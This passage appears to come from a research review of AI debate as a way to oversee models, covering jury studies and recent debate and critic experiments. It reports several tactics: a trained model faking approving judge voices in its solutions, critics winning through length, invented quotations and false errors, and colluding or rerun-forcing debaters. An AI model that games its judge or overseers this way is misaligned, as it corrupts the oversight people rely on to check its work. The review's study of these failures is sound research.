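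In a simplified example with invented numbers, Bob and Alice are equally likely to be right. Bob has an 80% chance of having proof if he is right, and Alice has a 40% chance if she is right. When neither produces proof, the arbitrator should rule for Alice, because Bob would probably have had proof if he were right. The arbitrator is then correct 80% of the time when Bob is right and every time when Alice is right, or 90% overall. An arbitrator working alone who finds proof 60% of the time (the average of 80% and 40%) and otherwise guesses is correct 80% of the time.

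The advantage disappears in this example if both parties have a 60% chance of holding proof, because the judge then learns nothing about who is right when neither presents any. Self-play makes the debaters equally capable, so they would usually be equally likely to hold proof, unless one answer is easier to prove than the other. A developer could still use the idea by telling the judge which side should win if neither proves its case. However, the judge in a debate is weaker than the debaters and could not investigate as well as they do, which is a stronger reason to rely on advocates than the one Shin gives.

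Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) is about motivating people to look for evidence. Suppose a committee will change a policy only if the evidence clearly favours one direction, and rewards investigators only if the policy changes. A lone investigator who has found evidence for one direction stops looking, because equally good evidence for the other would cancel it and lose them the reward. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own direction wins, will both keep looking. Each has reason to hide whatever hurts their cause, so the committee depends on the other to find it.

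This explains why an opponent could be worth having when developers reward AI systems for verdicts. But in both Shin's model and Dewatripont and Tirole's, the decision maker weighs the available evidence correctly. The models give reasons to expect that an opponent will uncover what Bob has left out, but not that a judge who has been frightened or flattered will recover once the opponent points this out.

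### What is different about AI debaters

The jury experiments may understate how well judges can punish manipulation, because courts don't ask jurors to punish it. Jurors are supposed to decide as if they had never heard the improper evidence. Even if they did this perfectly, the lawyer who introduced it would be no worse off, so courts rely on other deterrents, such as mistrials, fines and professional discipline. AI debaters can't lose a law licence, so the penalty has to come through the verdict or some other part of their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed telling the judge to rule against a debater whom the opponent has shown to be misleading, but mock jurors have rarely received such an instruction.

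Judges might not follow it. In another of the Chicago experiments, juries heard the same housebreaking case with different legal definitions of insanity, and the definitions made almost no difference to their verdicts.

Courts have an advantage over a basic debate because the trial judge rules on objections, while the jury, which may never hear the disputed material, decides the case. A developer could copy this arrangement by having the debaters exchange speeches in advance and having a second model rule on objections before the debate's judge reads anything. Many legal rules suit such a system because they are easy to check, such as a rule against mentioning convictions over a certain age. A rule against a misleading tone would be much harder to apply.

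Trial judges also make mistakes when screening evidence. Kovera and a colleague asked trial judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony, and the soundness of the research made little difference to their decisions, as she describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that trial judges often could not disregard information they knew they should not use, such as a past conviction, though they managed it in some situations. Self-play would also train debaters to get past a model that ruled on objections, a pressure that trial judges don't face.

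Lawyers usually have to argue their client's side. If the client is in the wrong, honest argument may have little chance of winning, so the lawyer has a reason to try other tactics. In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater chooses its own answer, and both can choose the right one. If debate rewards true answers, fewer debaters should end up defending wrong ones. In many experiments, however, the developer assigns the answers, so half the debaters must defend a wrong one, like a lawyer with a guilty client.

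AI debaters also get far more practice. A lawyer may see a few dozen jury verdicts in a career and can seldom be sure what caused them. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the debaters received 512 verdicts in every training step. A tactic that lawyers have never discovered, or that wins cases too rarely for them to notice, could become routine in a debater within days. The modest effects of improper evidence in mock trials are therefore a poor guide to what a trained debater could achieve.

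Developers can use the equivalent of a mistrial much more freely than courts can. After a mistrial, the new jurors have never heard the improper evidence, so they do not have to forget it. Rerunning a debate before a fresh judge takes little effort and removes the whole effect of a trick, however strongly it influenced the first judge.

But a debater who is losing would welcome a new debate. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning and can tell when he is about to lose. If he can force one rerun by using an obvious trick, his chance rises to 19%, and with unlimited reruns he will eventually win. If Alice were losing, she could force a rerun by falsely accusing Bob of cheating. American courts have faced this problem, and in *Oregon v. Kennedy* (1982) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who deliberately provoke the defence into asking for a mistrial cannot try the defendant again. A developer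 could likewise count the debate as a loss for whoever caused the rerun, but someone would have to decide whether Bob had cheated or Alice had falsely accused him.

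## Experiments with AI debaters and judges

Experiments with AI debaters can show what happens when advocates practise thousands of times before the same kind of judge, which mock trials can't. But they often don't separate exposing an error, for instance by showing that a step in a proof fails, from exposing a tactic, for instance by showing that capital letters or a confident tone are swaying the judge. The hope that manipulation will lose in a debate depends on opponents exposing tactics, but nearly all the evidence from AI debaters is about exposing errors.

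### When nobody can reply

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested how AI judges respond to a forceful falsehood when no debater can reply to it. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a language model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another defended a wrong answer emotionally and without admitting any doubt. A third copy read both in random order, chose one and rated its confidence. Agarwal and Khanna repeated this with five small open models and with length limits from 30 to 300 words.

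Even the smaller models wrote false arguments that beat true ones, and the judge was often confident in its mistake. Agarwal and Khanna measure this with a weighted error rate, which divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong choices by its total confidence in all its choices. A judge that is wrong on two questions out of ten with confidence 0.9, and right on the other eight with confidence 0.6, has an ordinary error rate of 20% and a weighted rate of 27%. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were 90 to 120 words long.

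The design can't show how much of this the forceful style caused, because the neutral speaker always gave the true answer, the forceful speaker always gave the false one, and no judge saw two neutral answers. Some judges may simply have shared the misconception.

Stronger models may also react differently to emotion. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 frontier models play jurors in criminal cases and varied the emotional appeal of the defendant's statement. Emotional appeals could hurt the defendant, possibly because the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency.

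An opponent may sometimes have no manipulative tactic to expose. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges assessing answers to questions about images shifted their judgements about as much, on average, when an answer came with an ordinary plausible explanation as when the explanation was deliberately persuasive. Warning such a judge about persuasion would not address the effect of ordinary explanations, so an opponent would do better to show where the explanation contradicts the image.

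### The first debate experiments

Early results with debate were mixed, according to Kenton et al. and Carro et al. In 2022, Alicia Parrish et al. found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi et al. found in 2023 that debate clearly improved on consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan et al. found gains with AI debaters, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. The same year, Samuel Arnesen et al. found that training debaters through self-play also made judges more accurate.

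In the successful experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of the gain probably came from retrieving evidence. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text in 2024, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

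### Training with and without a critic

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the best evidence so far that an opponent can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, since developers would need debate mainly for tasks where nobody has the answers.

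In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes it won. In the debate version, the same network also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and received the remaining share of votes as its reward. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy directly on the correct answers.

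| Reward came from | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a fallible judge and training on the truth. The gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

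Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without the correct answers cannot see when it starts to fall. A method that requires stopping at the right moment is therefore of little use. Debate took longer to peak, but it did not need such careful timing.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Plain accuracy can mislead, because a judge that accepted every solution would be right 75% of the time once the model solved three-quarters of the problems. In the baseline, the correlation fell steadily while the model's reward rose, but with a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer.

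#### How the model fooled the judge

Without a critic, the model learned to impersonate the judge or a nonexistent opponent in its solutions and write that they agreed with it. This happened in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss drops nine numbered letters one at a time onto a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever is on top. At lunch a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. The model answered 128, and the judge accepted it. The opponent could find no flaws in one passage of the solution, and the judge praised that passage's logic. But the model had assumed that letter 9 arrives before the secretary types anything else.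 The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later or the secretary might already have typed it.

With a critic in training, the model did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The opponent therefore reduced manipulation. Kenton and colleagues describe critics who attacked the mathematics, but none who told the judge that the approving voices were fake. The trick probably stopped working because a specific objection made the judge re-examine the solution, and invented praise then had little influence.

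In one example, the problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression, and the proposer's answer came to about 15.86. In under 100 words, the critic explained that this value required an equation to have three positive solutions when it had only one. The judge agreed and ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough that a judge could not have spotted the mistake just by asking whether the answer looked reasonable.

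Criticism seems to have mattered more than competition. In another test, the judge saw two solutions from the same model and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to fool the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness and neither solution included criticism of the other.

#### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's speeches. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic gave much longer speeches and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate.

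Kenton and colleagues expect that critics trained this way will usually learn to hack the judge if developers put no limits on them. In the main version of the debate, the proposer spoke only once, so it could not object to the critic's length. The word limit removed the trick without anyone having to recognise or expose it, but it also made it harder for the critic to explain a subtle error.

The judge's instructions already told it to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. A weakened judge with the same kind of warning still believed quotations the critic had invented. Giving the proposer a rebuttal helped that judge a lot. Its verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved without a rebuttal. The rebuttals combined mathematics with accusations against the critic,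 so it is unclear from this result whether the accusations helped.

#### Can a critic learn to be honest?

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic according to the correct answers while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. Either way, a critic that can tell whether a solution is right can still struggle to convince the judge, even in mathematics, where it can point to the faulty line.

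The researchers also instructed the players to deceive. Proposers told to hide a subtle mistake soon ignored the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge kept believing them, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because users would see only the proposer's first answer, and the critic's role is to challenge that answer as strongly as possible. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. They were still uneasy about critics that claimed catastrophic flaws in capital letters, since a limit strict enough to prevent this may also suppress useful criticism.

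When models were trained on a fifth of the data, what they learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the mathematics they learned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while the mathematics needed differs. This is another reason for concern, since a few exploitable questions could teach a model tricks that it uses everywhere. In principle, it should also help an opponent, which would see the same tricks in many debates.

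### Simulating training by choosing the best attempts

To study what training does to debaters at lower cost, Arcadia Alignment generated many speeches and kept those that did best with the judge, instead of training the debaters. For each question it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model then judged each exchange in one word, and Arcadia used the probability the model gave to that word as the proposer's chance of winning.

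The method imitates training by drawing *n* attempts at random and keeping the most successful. If *N* attempts are ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping the one ranked *r* is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* - ((*r* - 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, ten draws select the best one 18% of the time, and twenty draws select it 33% of the time. The researchers first favour the critiques that damage each solution most, then the solutions that best withstand those critiques. This imitates in a single step the pressure that self-play puts on both sides.

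On programming tasks without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge favored raised the proposer's chance of winning but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On both tasks, adding a rebuttal helped further, and debate beat giving the proposer an equal amount of extra reasoning, which suggests that the criticism itself helped. On formal proofs, the rebuttal hurt results.

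As mentioned in the discussion of false accusations, choosing the most damaging critiques added little beyond having an ordinary critic. A follow-up analysis posted below the article suggests a reason. Most of the benefit of generating more critiques came from averaging the judge's response over them, and selecting the harshest did very little except in programming debates with rebuttals.

In one programming example, a solution used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk that has to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique tried several small cases and found no mismatch, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used one of the same cases, in which the walk starts in the middle of a line of three points. It said that the formula gave 6 steps and the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

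Both the formula and the critique were wrong. The walker needs one step to reach the first end and, on average, four more to reach the other, so the right answer is 5. The judge replied with a single word, which left no room to check the arithmetic. An equally specific but false counterexample to a correct solution might have persuaded it just as well.

Selecting among ready-made speeches is a weak substitute for training, because it can't reveal a trick that emerges only after thousands of debates on different questions. The critic's failure to add more under selection is therefore weaker evidence than the result of Kenton and colleagues' training runs, in which debate helped only when the critic learned alongside the proposer.

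### What the judge does with a critique

Elasky and colleagues examined whether judges checked what critics told them. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

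| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
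| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | -0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions and the judge treated objections as claims to check. Every debating model was better at recognising a correct solution than at producing one, including the two for which debate made no difference, so that gap alone does not explain when debate helps. In the three successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score, which suggests they were relying on its ability.

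With only five pairs, this pattern is promising but not conclusive. The size of the gains also depended on the instructions, since a simpler prompt for the first pair's judge improved consultancy results and cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In the three successful pairs, verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after the opening speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, so rebuttals made little difference. A rebuttal did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but the critic in that experiment had learned to bluff, and a rebuttal has little to correct when the first critique is honest.

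That difference is also the main objection to counting this as evidence about debate, since nobody rewarded these critics for defeating a solution. One reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post about the work, commented that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers replied that they were testing a collaborative game. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added a mathematics task to the post and restated their condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. The results support giving a capable judge an independent second opinion, but they don't show what happens when critics are rewarded for winning.

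Some gains from debate may come just from collecting more opinions. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a new version of the 2018 game in which debaters reveal parts of a picture. Consultancy became less accurate as the agents got better at choosing what to show a fixed judge, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate did barely better than pooling the judge's verdicts on random parts of the picture.

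### Errors and tactics

The critics in these experiments mostly pointed to skipped steps, failing test cases and wrong squares in a grid. Their success shows that an opponent can expose errors, and that this sometimes leaves a proposer with nothing to gain from tricks. It doesn't show that a judge who hears "my opponent is using jargon to impress you" will discount the jargon.

Searches found no experiment that varied only whether an opponent named the tactic. The AI wardens described earlier did name tactics, but they had no stake in the outcome and the manipulative adviser could not reply. Liu and colleagues put tactics inside a debate, but nobody named the tactics. The opponent was also weaker than a real one, because its rebuttal was left unchanged and so answered a version of the argument the judge never read.

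Their detective debates could be adapted to fill the gap. One group of judges would read an honest debate. A second would read a debate in which Bob uses a trick and Alice answers only his evidence, and a third would read one in which she also names the trick. A fourth would read one in which Bob is honest and Alice accuses him of using a trick.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Alice names the trick, against Alice answers only the evidence | What exposing the tactic adds |
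| Alice names the trick, against an honest debate | Whether Bob still gains by using it |
| Alice accuses an honest Bob, against an honest debate | What a false accusation earns |

Such an experiment would need many more people than the 369 in the original. If judges split about evenly without the trick, it takes roughly 530 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8.6 percentage points at the 5% significance level. Testing whether exposing the trick halves that effect takes about 2,100 per group. Liu and colleagues' estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant on its own.

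#### Tasks with checkable answers

Most of the experiments used mathematics, programming or puzzles, because researchers need to know the right answer to measure accuracy. These tasks are also easier to judge, since a judge who can rerun a calculation doesn't need to know why a solution sounded convincing. On questions about research strategy or medical ethics, the judge may have nothing to rerun, and the opponent's only reply may be to name the tactic. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder in such areas to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

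Debates about contested facts are a step in that direction. Carro and colleagues, who studied prior beliefs, and Rahman and colleagues, who studied COVID-19 claims, found gains for human judges. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. But these questions still had right answers.

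For tasks without known correct answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth during evaluation. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but a trick that fooled both judges would be mistaken for progress.

### Replacing the contest with cooperation

If critics learn to bluff because they gain by winning, developers could ask the models to settle their disagreement instead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models began with different answers. In each turn, they identified the premise or step on which they differed, and then each either kept its own answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the final verdict. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer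 throughout.

The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one was right.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

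Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, models and judges. But with the first pair, showing the judge two separate consultants worked better than cooperation. Taking the better model's first answer would have beaten cooperation overall, though a developer would have to know which model was better.

The models agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Suppose the judge chooses correctly between two opposing arguments with probability *q*, and the models agree on the truth with probability *T* and fail to agree with probability *D*. Debate then has an accuracy of about *q*, and cooperation has an accuracy of about *T* + *Dq*. Because *D* is close to zero, cooperation does better when the models agree on the truth more often than the judge would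 choose it, which favours cooperation with weak judges. With two stronger judges, debate did better by about three points.

The same arithmetic shows that a manipulator would only have to persuade the other model, since the judge approves whatever the two agree on. The models were not hard to persuade. When choosing whether to keep or change its answer, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 36% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". They assume that the models follow their instructions and argue in good faith, and they acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both cooperation and debate.

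They also did no training, which would require a reward. If both models gained whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, they would share an interest in any answer that sounded convincing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei made debate zero-sum partly to avoid that kind of collusion. Rewarding the models only for true answers would require someone to know the truth. The closest evidence from training is discouraging. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

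Developers could still borrow the search for the crux by having two debaters agree on the exact claim that divides them before they argue about it in front of the judge. This would help an honest debater, because a narrow question leaves less room for padding and emotional appeals. A dishonest debater would have reason to misstate the crux or keep it vague, and the judge would have to decide which debater was avoiding the question.
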